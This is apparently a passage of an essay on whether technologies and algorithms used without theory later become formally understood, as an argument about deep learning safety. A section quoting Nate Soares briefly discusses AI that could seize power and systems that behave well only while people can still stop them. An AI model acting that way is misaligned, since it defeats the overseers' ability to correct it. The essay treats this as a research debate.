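With a boiler at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 K), Carnot's limit on efficiency is about 21%. With the boiler at 180 °C (453 K), the limit is about 35%. Watt's engines had efficiencies of only a few per cent. The limit is a formal result, proved from the laws of thermodynamics, and it holds for every heat engine, including ones nobody has built yet. But the proof doesn't provide a method for getting close to the limit.

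Engineers had learned by trial that hot, high-pressure steam saves fuel. Richard Trevithick was building high-pressure engines around 1800, and from 1811 Cornish mine owners regularly published figures for the work each engine did per bushel of coal. Engineers could validate the engines this way without a theory, and the engines improved a great deal. The theory was more useful for later machines. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that followed Carnot's ideal cycle, though he had to depart from the cycle to make the engine run. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which uses the steam engine as a precedent, rightly adds that thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines.

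High-pressure steam transformed industry and transport in the first half of the nineteenth century, but boiler explosions killed many people. An official American estimate from 1848 put the toll on steamboats since 1816 at more than 230 explosions and about 2,500 deaths. According to Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), engineers quickly learned about heat, the action of steam in the cylinder and the strength of materials, but they understood little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion affects it. As a result, the safety devices they added did not work. Accident rates fell rapidly only after engineers understood how boilers generate steam, well after the middle of the century.

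The theories of the machine's efficiency and its safety were thus separate achievements, decades apart. Similarly, a theory of deep learning could predict how accurate a larger network will be without explaining its dangerous failures.

A boiler explosion at Greenwich in 1803 was due to poor training rather than missing science. According to the historian Richard Hills, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), the boy who had been trained to run the engine went off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. For decades, designers and operators made boilers safer largely by learning from accidents, as Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) recounts. They could do this because each explosion left other engineers alive to study it.

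### Flight

The aeroplane fits LeCun's pattern less well. Wilbur and Orville Wright started from published tables of lift, but their gliders did not perform as the tables predicted, so in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured small model wings of many shapes. They flew under power in 1903. Martin Kutta had published a mathematical account of lift in 1902, Nikolai Joukowski independently reached a similar one in 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl's theory of complete wings appeared in 1918. Theory and machine developed together, and careful measurement came before both the first powered flight and the theory that engineers eventually used.

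Physicists had also known the equations for the flow of air since the 1840s, but they could not solve them for a whole aircraft, and engineers still test model aircraft in wind tunnels. People can likewise know the exact rules of a neural network without being able to derive its behaviour.

Even a mature theory did not prevent surprises. In 1988, a large part of the fuselage roof tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243 in mid-air. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the accident to question whether every technological failure results from an error that somebody could in principle have foreseen.

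### Anaesthesia

William Morton demonstrated surgery under ether in Boston in 1846. Researchers still do not agree on how general anaesthetics make people unconscious, although surgeons rely on them every day.

They do have a good rule for predicting an anaesthetic's strength. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently noticed that the gases and vapours that dissolve best in oil are also the most potent. The rule is that C × S is roughly constant, where C is the concentration (as a fraction of normal air pressure) at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts, and S is the ratio of the drug's concentration in olive oil to its concentration in the gas above the oil. For nitrous oxide, C is about 1.04 and S about 1.4, which gives 1.5. For halothane, C is about 0.0075 and S about 224, which gives 1.7. Halothane is almost 140 times as potent, yet the two products differ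 by only about 15%.

Because of the rule, many scientists believed for decades that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But some substances that dissolve well in oil do not anaesthetise, and experiments in the 1980s showed that anaesthetics also act on a protein with no fat around it. Most researchers now look for the mechanism in proteins on the surface of nerve cells. Much like Julesz's rule about textures, the rule predicts well but probably misled people about the cause.

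Doctors made anaesthesia safe without knowing how it worked. At first it was dangerous, and chloroform killed a healthy fifteen-year-old within months of its introduction in 1847. Doctors learned to control the dose, trained specialists, and later monitored each patient's breathing and blood oxygen continuously. This was easier because they treated one patient at a time, the effect wore off, and someone was there who could turn off the gas.

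*AI and World Models* (2026) takes the stricter view that an engineered device can have a valid safety case only if there is a theory of the device and tests have confirmed it. The paper accepts an "input-output theory", which predicts the device's output for any given input. Anaesthesia is therefore not a clear counterexample, because an anaesthetist's knowledge of doses comes close to such a theory for ordinary patients, even though it includes no mechanism. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a large language model responds to its inputs, which can be any text.

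### Cryptography

Cryptography is perhaps the clearest case of a craft that became a mathematical science. The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* that he tells his students the subject was like alchemy before Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's in 1976. It did not become rigorous mainly through study of the old ciphers.

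Most of the old ciphers turned out to be insecure. The Vigenère cipher, which many people thought unbreakable for about three centuries, shifts each letter of a message along the alphabet by an amount taken from a repeating keyword. If the keyword has five letters, every fifth letter of the message moves by the same amount. A codebreaker can therefore sort the letters into five groups and work out the shift for each group, because some letters are more common than others. Friedrich Kasiski published a general attack of this kind in 1863. Enough study turned this heuristic system into a well understood one by showing that it was insecure.

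One older cipher did better. The one-time pad, which engineers developed around 1917, also shifts letters, but it uses a random key as long as the message and never uses the key again. Number the letters from 0 to 25. If m is a letter of the message and k the matching letter of the key, the encrypted letter is

c = m + k (mod 26),

where "mod 26" means that the count starts again at 0 after 25. For any m and any c, exactly one of the 26 equally likely keys turns m into c. The probability of seeing c is therefore 1/26 whatever m was, so someone who intercepts c learns nothing about m. Shannon proved this about thirty years after the cipher came into use. The one-time pad is a genuine example of a heuristic system that became a formal one without any change to the design.

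Shannon also proved that every cipher with such perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as everything it protects, which makes it impractical for most purposes. Cryptographers responded by choosing a weaker property and designing new systems to have it. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of security that can be described as a game. An attacker picks two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one of them, chosen at random, and guesses which it is. The system is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can win with a probability noticeably above 1/2. A proof that a system meets this definition usually shows how to convert any successful attack into a fast solution of a mathematical problem believed to be hard, such as one related to factoring large numbers.

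Nobody has proved that those problems are hard, so the guarantees are conditional. Some of the most widely used components lack even a conditional proof. People trust the standard cipher AES, which protects much of the world's data, because experts have tried to break it for more than two decades and failed. Modern cryptography thus consists of proofs that depend on a few components people trust because of tests. That may be a realistic model for AI, but it requires a precise definition of the property to be proved, and "the attacker cannot guess which message was encrypted" is easier to define than "the system does no harm".

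Barak thinks LeCun's street light analogy is partly right, because a demand for theory should not hold back useful methods. But people who want to understand a field, rather than solve one particular problem in it, do well to start with the cases they can analyze and extend their understanding from there. Cryptographers began with the one-time pad, which almost nobody could use, and the definitions they developed from such simple cases now apply to practical systems.

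### Replacement

Alchemy is a poor precedent for the claim that heuristic systems become formal. Chemists abandoned the alchemists' theories rather than proving them, and kept the equipment and many of the recipes. A neural network is more like a recipe than a theory, since it works, but recipes have also tended to disappear once they were explained. People had dyed cloth red with madder root for thousands of years before Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann worked out the chemistry of its red dye and made it artificially in 1868. Within a few years, the synthetic dye had largely replaced madder.

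People came to understand the Vigenère cipher at about the time they found a reason to stop using it. Similarly, by the time Clausius wrote about thermodynamics, engineers were building steam engines very different from Newcomen's. For AI, this suggests that a mature theory may mainly help people design other systems, which would be very valuable but would not make the networks already in use any safer in the meantime.

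### A selected sample

LeCun's examples are all famous successes, which weakens the inference from them. Suppose engineers built 100 technologies without a theory, and 30 later acquired one. If people still remember half of those 30 but only a tenth of the other 70, they remember 15 technologies that acquired a theory and 7 that didn't. Theory then followed practice in about 68% of the remembered cases, but in only 30% of all cases. These numbers are invented, but there is a reason to expect a bias in this direction.

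The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, separates practical instructions for making something work from knowledge of why it works, as Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) explains. According to Econlib's summary of his argument, know-how based on trial and error can run into dead ends because it does not explain why a technique works. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) credits him with showing that innovations follow one another in a self-sustaining way only when people have scientific explanations for them. If Mokyr is right, technologies that acquired a theory kept improving and became famous, while many others stalled and were forgotten.

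The delays also vary so much that they support almost no forecast, and their measured length depends a good deal on which theory one pairs with which artefact.

| Technology | In use from | Theory | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacle lenses | about 1290 | Kepler's theory of lenses, 1611 | about 320 years |
| Telescope | 1608 | Kepler's theory of lenses, 1611 | 3 years |
| Steam engine | 1712 | Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824 | 112 years |
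| Aeroplane | 1903 | Prandtl's theory of wings, 1918 | 15 years |
| Radio | about 1895 | Shannon's information theory, 1948 | about 53 years |
| Radio | about 1895 | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves, 1865 | theory came 30 years earlier |
| Electronic computer | about 1945 | Turing's theory of computation, 1936 | theory came 9 years earlier |
| General anaesthesia | 1846 | none that researchers agree on | 180 years so far |

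Radio supports LeCun's view if the relevant theory is information theory, which came later. But Guglielmo Marconi could hardly have sent radio signals if James Clerk Maxwell had not predicted the waves and Heinrich Hertz had not looked for them. Mathematics also has cases where theory lagged far behind practice. For example, the usual speed of the simplex method, an algorithm, went unexplained for half a century.

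*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from LeCun's example. It agrees that Watt developed his steam engine without thermodynamics, but concludes that for very complex systems practice "may permanently outpace" theory. It notes that people farmed for ten thousand years before molecular biology existed. The historical record is compatible with both conclusions, since technologies commonly work before there is a theory to explain them, and the theory sometimes comes later.

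### Whether the precedents apply to AI

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, rejected LeCun's comparison in a 2023 interview with VentureBeat. He said earlier engineering was built on natural science whose mechanisms people already understood. An engineer can design a dam for a stream or a river because the same theory of water covers both, whereas language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". His description of earlier engineering fits modern dams but not early steam engines. In 1712 Newcomen could draw on recent discoveries about air pressure, but nobody had a sound theory of heat. When engineers later moved to high pressure, engines failed in ways that experience with lower pressures had not prepared anyone for.

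A better reason to doubt the comparison is that Watt designed every part of his engine and could say what each was for. In May 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was asked whether ChatGPT had surprised him even though he had built it. He replied that "what we build is a process which builds the thing", and he too called the process alchemy. In this respect a trained network is more like ether than an engine, because people discovered that ether worked and did not design it to. Ether is also the precedent that still lacks a theory. But researchers can inspect and alter every weight in a network, which no anaesthetist can do with a brain.

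Nate Soares, who had just become head of MIRI, thought the important difference was the consequences of failure. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), he accepted that trial and error had produced many useful AI systems but argued that it would not be enough for a machine far more intelligent than people. He described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the program's designs used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, ignoring the capacitors that a human designer would have used. Tests in a simulation that left out radio waves could not have revealed that such a design was possible, and the circuit would have failed in a room without the computer.

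Soares also cited precedents for theory coming first. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one. Shannon explained in 1950 how a machine could in principle play perfect chess, 46 years before Deep Blue, the computer Soares had in mind. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. This last case is less clear, because Kolmogorov was also formalising what gamblers and insurers had long been doing when they calculated with probabilities. Like LeCun, Soares picked successful cases.

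A commenter replied that modern AI is like computer graphics, a field of useful approximations in which nobody bothers to prove that a new technique is better. He suggested testing for safety early, while the systems were no more capable than children, and keeping the safest designs as the systems became more capable. Soares answered that the builders of rule-based "expert systems" in the 1970s could have said the same about their ad hoc rules, until Judea Pearl and others found a theory of reasoning with probabilities that replaced many of them. The commenter objected that the theory had replaced them in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were the real successor in most others. The commenter seems to be more accurate about the history. His safety proposal is weaker because it assumes what it needs to show, that good behaviour in a weak system will continue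 in a strong one.

Soares was gloomier eight years later. "AI used to be a science," he wrote in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), meaning that researchers had once tried to understand thinking and now mostly trained ever larger networks. He expected three difficulties:

1. Research that explains how an AI works will also show people how to make it more powerful, probably before it shows them how to make it safe.
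2. Without a mature science, regulators cannot tell a real safety solution from a fake one.
3. The theory has to work the first time an AI could actually seize power. Earlier tests, in which the AI had no such opportunity, may not be a good guide.

To illustrate the last difficulty, he pointed out that Newton's mechanics had given very accurate predictions for centuries but would send a spacecraft off course if it travelled close to the speed of light.

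One reader compared his opening to saying that "aerodynamics used to be a science until people started building planes". According to another, the Wright brothers kept improving their gliders, discovered that much of the accepted theory was wrong, and collected their own data. In this account, they solved the steering problem quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on, rather than solving it in theory and then adding an engine. On this view, people will learn to control AI systems by building more capable ones. A third participant doubted the parallel, because AI developers can make progress with far less understanding of their systems than the Wrights needed.

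The glider example answers Soares's first difficulty better than his third. It shows that work on performance can produce the knowledge needed for control. But Soares was thinking of systems that might behave well only while people could still stop them. A glider flies the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and a crash at Kitty Hawk endangered only the pilot.

Both sides still use the word "alchemy". Zico Kolter subtitled his 2024 talk *Is this really science?* "A lukewarm defense of alchemy" (Kolter 2024, conference listing), and Yudkowsky and Soares called a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (*Resources for Chapter 11*). Critics quoted in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* complain that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The same complaint applies to a list of inventions that preceded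 their theories.

Relying on a theory that arrives late is harder when products change quickly and accidents cause greater losses. Leveson wrote in 2004 that turning a basic discovery into a commercial product took about 30 years early in the twentieth century, but now took two or three, and that the product might then be obsolete in five. Most of the delays in the table are longer than that. She also observed that single accidents were causing greater losses, so engineers could no longer depend on learning from them and had to put more effort into preventing the first one.

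## Algorithms that gained a theory and algorithms that did not

Algorithms provide a more precise test than whole technologies of the claim that heuristic systems become formally understood. Because an algorithm is a fixed list of instructions, we can say exactly which property people wanted to understand, what they proved about it, and how much the version in the proof differs from the one in use. Quicksort was an easy case. The algorithms below are harder, and engineers still rely on some of them without fully understanding why they work so well.

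### The simplex method

The best-known success is the simplex method, which solves linear programs. In a linear program, one wants to make a weighted sum of some variables as large as possible while other weighted sums stay within limits. A bakery, for example, may want the most profitable mix of bread and cake from a limited supply of flour, sugar and oven time. With d variables and n limits, the problem is to

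maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b,

where x is the list of variables, c contains the profits, and A and b describe the limits. The points that satisfy every limit form a d-dimensional solid with flat sides, and if there is a best point at all, one of the corners is normally as good as any other point.

In 1947 George Dantzig proposed the simplex method, which starts at one corner of the solid of possible solutions and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. When several edges lead to better corners, a pivot rule determines which to take. The solid has no dents, so a corner at least as good as all its neighbours is at least as good as every other point. Mathematicians could therefore prove that the answer is right whenever the method stops, but they could not explain why it stops so soon. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex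 Method*, date its first use to early 1948 and report that the number of steps in practice still grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed slightly squashed cubes on which a simple pivot rule leads past every corner. A version with three variables is to maximise x₃ subject to

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1,
x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4,
x₂/4 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1 − x₂/4.

At each of the eight corners, every variable is at its lower or upper limit. When one variable moves, the limits on the later ones move too. Suppose the pivot rule first tries to switch x₁ to its other limit, then x₂, then x₃, and makes the first switch that increases x₃. The walk starts at zero and proceeds as follows.

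| Step | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3/4 | 13/16 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/4 | 15/16 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With three variables, the method takes seven steps, although a single edge joins the first corner to the last. With d variables, it takes 2^d − 1 steps. For 50 variables that is about 10^15 steps, or 36 years at a million steps per second. Ordinary problems of that size take a fraction of a second. Researchers soon found similarly slow examples for almost every deterministic pivot rule.

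The worst case was thus a poor guide to practice. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Karl Heinz Borgwardt, Stephen Smale and others studied the average case. They proved that some versions of the method take polynomial time on average on random linear programs, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But real linear programs do not look random, and the mathematician Alan Edelman warned against thinking of a random matrix as a typical one.

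### Smoothed analysis

Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, a paper that they first presented in 2001, proposed a compromise. An adversary picks the worst problem it can find, and then chance adds a little noise to every number in it. If T(x) is the running time on input x, g is a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve, and σ is the size of the noise relative to the input, the three measures are

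worst case: the maximum of T(x) over all x,
average case: the expected value of T(x) for random x,
smoothed case: the maximum over all x of the expected value of T(x + σg).

The smoothed case is the worst case when there is no noise and becomes the average case when there is a lot. A shorter paper of the same name, *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, compares the measure to blurring a graph of the running time, which removes tall, narrow spikes but leaves broad hills, and then reading off the highest peak.

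Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method takes smoothed polynomial time, 54 years after Dantzig invented the method. *A Friendly Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Dadush and Huiberts, 2017) gives the main term of Spielman and Teng's bound as d⁵⁵n⁸⁶σ⁻³⁰ steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a small problem with 10 variables, 20 limits and σ = 0.01, this is about 10^227 steps. The solid defined by those limits has at most 184,756 corners, the number of ways to choose 10 limits out of 20. The bound is therefore useless as a forecast for such a problem, but it was important because it ruled out exponential growth.

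Others then improved the figure. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2022), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, reduced the power of 1/σ to 3/2. In 2025, Bach and Huiberts reached

σ^(−1/2) × d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4),

which is about 38,000 for the same small problem, again without the constant. They also constructed problems on which every pivot rule needs a number of steps that grows almost as fast as σ^(−1/2), so nobody can improve this part of the bound much further. The question that Spielman and Teng posed is close to settled. Whether it was the right question is less clear.

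*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black et al., 2025) argues that the noise does not match anything in practice. In most real linear programs, fewer than one in a thousand entries of A are nonzero, but the noise makes them all nonzero. Adding noise only to the nonzero entries does not work, because the walk on the Klee-Minty cube still visits every corner if each 1/4 in the example above is changed slightly. The theorem also gives better guarantees for noisier data, whereas solver makers advise their customers to enter data as precisely as possible. And the numbers in a real problem may depend on one another. In the well-known test problem PILOT4, independently changing the untidy-looking numbers in one limit by 0.1% makes the original solution violate that limit by 150% on average.

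Bach and colleagues started from how people use the method in practice rather than from a convenient assumption. They read textbooks and the code of two open-source solvers, and they talked to developers of two commercial ones. Every major solver they examined deliberately shifts the limits, or the weights in the objective, by random amounts about as large as the errors it already tolerates, typically around one millionth. Developers knew that this made the programs faster but had no theory of why. Bach and colleagues proved that with such shifts the expected number of steps is polynomial, provided that the problem is sensibly scaled and the solid is not too wide. Because the program itself makes the shifts, the proof does not depend on a guess about the data. The researchers then measured the width of standard test problems and found it moderate in most cases.

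The result still applies to an algorithm closely related to the commercial programs, not to the programs themselves, because it assumes exact arithmetic and a pivot rule that is convenient for proofs. Even so, it shows what 78 years of study can achieve. The explanation came partly from details of the code that theorists had long treated as incidental.

Engineers could also have switched from the simplex method to an algorithm with a better guarantee. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, but it was too slow in practice for the proof alone to make engineers switch. Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984 was both provably polynomial-time and fast in practice, and solvers now offer interior-point methods alongside the simplex method.

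### A* search

A* (pronounced "A star") finds the shortest route through a network, such as the shortest drive between two towns or the fewest moves that solve a puzzle. Its theory took only two years. In 1966, James Doran and Donald Michie described the Graph Traverser, a program that always explored whichever position a rule of thumb estimated to be nearest the goal. It often found a route, but not necessarily the shortest. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, who were planning paths for a robot called Shakey, added the distance already travelled to the estimate of the distance remaining. In 1968 they published a proof that this method finds the shortest route if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance.

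For every place n that the search has reached, let g(n) be the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) the estimated cost of continuing from n to the goal. A* always explores next the place with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

and it stops when the place it picks is the goal. The estimate is called admissible if it is never too high, that is, if h(n) ≤ h\*(n) for every n, where h\*(n) is the true cost of the cheapest continuation. On a road map, the straight-line distance is admissible, because no road is shorter.

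The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that A* is about to return a route of cost C although the cheapest route costs only C\*. Somewhere along the cheapest route there is a place n that A* has reached by the best path but not yet explored. For this place,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + h\*(n) = C\* < C.

So f(n) is lower than the value for the goal, and A* would have explored n first. (The argument also requires that no road has a negative cost, that the search can revise g(n) when it finds a better path, and that it eventually ends.)

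A* can miss the shortest route if it overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose a direct road to the goal is 10 km long, and another route goes 4 km to a village and then 4 km to the goal. If the estimate from the village is 3 km, the estimated total for that route, f, is 7 km, so A* explores the village and finds the 8 km route. If the estimate is 7 km, f is 11 km, so A* returns the 10 km road.

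The estimate can remain a rule of thumb, and a user who can show that it is never too high gets a formal guarantee about the answer. The guarantee does not cover time or memory. An estimate of zero everywhere meets this condition but makes the search spread in all directions, and even with good estimates the number of places to explore can grow exponentially with the length of the route. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved a theorem about efficiency for estimates that meet a stricter condition called consistency. In 1972 they published a correction claiming that the stricter condition was unnecessary, but Rina Dechter and Judea Pearl showed in 1985 that the claim was wrong.

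### MYCIN and its certainty factors

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It contained several hundred rules from specialists, of the form "if the patient has this finding, then suspect that organism". Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1 for how much the finding should raise or lower belief in the rule's conclusion. The designers justified their method for combining these numbers mainly by how well the program performed, and did not derive it from probability theory.

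Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN with unusual care in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how the program worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. For each case, MYCIN, five faculty specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended a treatment based on the same written summary. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside experts rated all 100 recommendations without knowing who had made them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

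The experts judged MYCIN's choices acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%. The treatments actually given scored 57.5%, the resident 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN never left a treatable infection uncovered, while the student did in three cases. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every treatable infection, but by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

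This test scientifically validated a heuristic system, but on only ten past cases. MYCIN got 52 acceptable ratings and the best faculty member got 50, which is better evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists than that it was better than all of them. The test also showed how hard it is to specify good advice. In one case, four of the experts would have prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, and the other four rated that choice unacceptable.

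The certainty factors had no comparable support. If two rules both favour a hypothesis, with factors a and b, MYCIN combines them as a + b − ab. If the rules disagree, it uses

(a + b) / (1 − min(|a|, |b|)).

David Heckerman illustrated this with an example about personality. If liking parties has a factor of 0.8 as evidence that someone is an extrovert, and liking solo backpacking trips has a factor of −0.5, the combined factor is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

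MYCIN's designers originally defined certainty factors in terms of probability, as the fraction of the remaining distance to certainty that a finding covers. This definition does not fit their combination rule, which gives the same result whatever order the findings arrive in. Suppose the hypothesis starts at 40%. A factor of 0.7 takes it 70% of the way to certainty, which is 82%, and a factor of −0.5 then halves this to 41%. In the opposite order, the probability first falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. Under the definition, the conclusion would therefore depend on which finding arrived first.

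Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found a reading without this defect. He related each factor to the likelihood ratio

λ = p(finding if the hypothesis is true) / p(finding if it is false).

By Bayes' theorem, a finding multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by λ, and the λs of independent findings multiply together. Heckerman showed that MYCIN's combination rule follows exactly if λ = 1/(1 − CF) for positive factors and λ = 1 + CF for negative ones. In the example, the parties give λ = 5 and the backpacking gives λ = 0.5. The product is 2.5, which converts back to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6, as before.

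The probabilistic interpretation requires strong assumptions. The findings must be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If a second finding with a factor of 0.8 merely repeats the first, MYCIN still multiplies the odds by 25 instead of 5, so a hypothesis that started at 20% reaches 86% when it should reach 56%. The chains of rules must also form a tree, which MYCIN's did not. The assumptions also generally fail when exactly one of three or more diagnoses is true, a common situation in medicine. MYCIN's rule for passing uncertainty along a chain cannot be interpreted probabilistically, because it does not account for what follows when an intermediate conclusion is probably false. Heckerman himself stressed that the assumptions are rarely true in practical applications.

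MYCIN's designers wanted to avoid the crude independence assumptions of simple probabilistic programs, but according to *The Certainty Factor Model* (2016), their method sometimes makes even stronger ones without stating them. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which MYCIN's creator Edward Shortliffe later wrote with Heckerman, recommends belief networks (the Bayesian networks of an earlier section) as a better-founded alternative. Theory therefore explained part of the heuristic, showed where it goes wrong and provided a successor, but it did not prove that MYCIN's advice was good. The evidence for that came from the trial, and it didn't depend on the arithmetic being right, since modest errors in the numbers often leave the choice of drug unchanged.

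### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of 0s and 1s, copies the better ones more often, swaps segments between pairs of them (crossover) and occasionally flips a bit at random (mutation). John Holland, who developed the method, gave it a theory in his 1975 book. The theory concerns schemata, which are patterns such as 1\*\*0, where an asterisk can be either digit. If m(t) strings in generation t match a given pattern, the expected number in the next generation satisfies

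E[m(t + 1)] ≥ m(t) × (f / f̄) × [1 − p_c × δ/(L − 1) − o × p_m].

Here f is the average fitness of the strings that match the pattern, f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, L is the length of the strings, δ is the distance between the first and last fixed positions, and o is the number of fixed positions. The probabilities of crossover and mutation are p_c and p_m. For example, if L = 8, p_c = 0.7, p_m = 0.001 and matching strings are 20% fitter than average, the number of copies of a pattern that fixes two neighbouring bits grows by at least about 8% per generation. If the pattern fixes the first and last bits instead, the theorem guarantees only that about 36% of the copies remain after one generation.

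The schema theorem is correct, but it covers only one generation, and f and f̄ change as the population does. It does not imply the building-block hypothesis, the bolder conclusion Holland and others drew that genetic algorithms succeed by finding short, fit patterns and joining them into longer ones. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland conceded that researchers often had little detailed understanding of why the method performs as it does, and proposed to test it on simple problems whose structure they knew completely.

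Their first "Royal Road" function should have been ideal for joining building blocks. It divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight and awards points only for blocks that consist entirely of 1s. They compared the genetic algorithm with several hill climbers, which change one string a little at a time. The simplest flips a random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls.

*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, 1993) reports that the genetic algorithm was expected to win but lost to the simplest hill climber. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations on average to find the best string, while the hill climber needed about 6,200. A major cause was "hitchhiking". When one string completes a block, its descendants take over the population and carry along any 0s it had in other blocks, so the population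 loses good material there.

Simple arithmetic explains the hill climber's figure. Filling one eight-bit block with 1s takes about 300 random flips within the block, a little more than the 256 possible patterns. Only one flip in eight lands in a given block, so filling it takes about 2,400 flips overall. Waiting for the slowest of eight blocks multiplies this by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or about 2.7, for a total near 6,500.

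Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm. It draws a new random string each time and immediately saves any complete block, so it works on all eight blocks at once and needs only about 700 evaluations (256 × 2.7). This confirms that combining blocks can speed up the search. But the idealised version has to recognise useful blocks, which a real genetic algorithm cannot do.

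Later theorists mostly gave up on schemata and calculated running times directly. Consider an algorithm that keeps one string of n bits, flips each bit with probability 1/n and accepts the result if it has at least as many 1s. When i zeros remain, the chance of an improvement is at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the expected waiting times gives at most

e × n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

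evaluations to reach all 1s, or about 825 for 64 bits. In 2001 Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener constructed what they called "real royal road" functions. They proved that a genetic algorithm with crossover solves these in polynomial time, while mutation alone takes exponential time. Dirk Sudholt later proved that crossover roughly halves the time even on the easy problem of collecting 1s.

These theorems are about real, if simplified, algorithms, but they concern functions that mathematicians designed for analysis. An engineer who uses a genetic algorithm to shape an antenna has no theorem that covers that problem, and usually cannot tell whether it resembles one of the royal road functions.

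### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing has been proved to find the best solution, but not in the form people use. Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi introduced it in 1983 for problems such as laying out computer chips. The program makes random changes to a solution and keeps every improvement. It also accepts a change that makes the solution worse by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls slowly. At first the program can escape poor solutions, and later it settles on a solution.

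Within a year, Stuart Geman and Donald Geman proved that the method converges on the best solution if T falls slowly enough, and in 1988 Bruce Hajek found the exact condition for schedules of the form

T = c / ln(k + 1),

where k counts the steps. The probability of being at a best solution tends to 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest trap, meaning the largest rise in cost that the program must accept to escape from a solution that isn't the best.

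Suppose that the deepest trap has depth 10 and that costs differ by at least 1. T should fall to about 0.2 for the program to reliably prefer the best solution to one that costs 1 more. The schedule then requires ln(k + 1) = 50, so k is about 5 × 10^21. At a billion steps per second, this takes about 160,000 years. For many problems, checking every possible solution would be faster. Engineers instead lower T by, say, 5% at a time, which takes it from 10 to 0.2 in 77 reductions. They get good solutions this way, but without the guarantee.

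The theory came almost at once, but the cooling schedule it describes is too slow to use in practice. It does explain why slower cooling tends to help and why a problem with a deeper trap is harder. But people rarely know how deep the deepest trap is, and the proof gives little idea of how good the result of a fast run will be.

### SAT solvers

The gap between practice and theory is probably most striking in programs that solve the satisfiability problem (SAT). The input is a list of clauses such as "a or not b", and the problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Engineers translate questions about circuits and software into this form. SAT is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe that every algorithm for it needs more than polynomial time in the worst case. Yet solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables.

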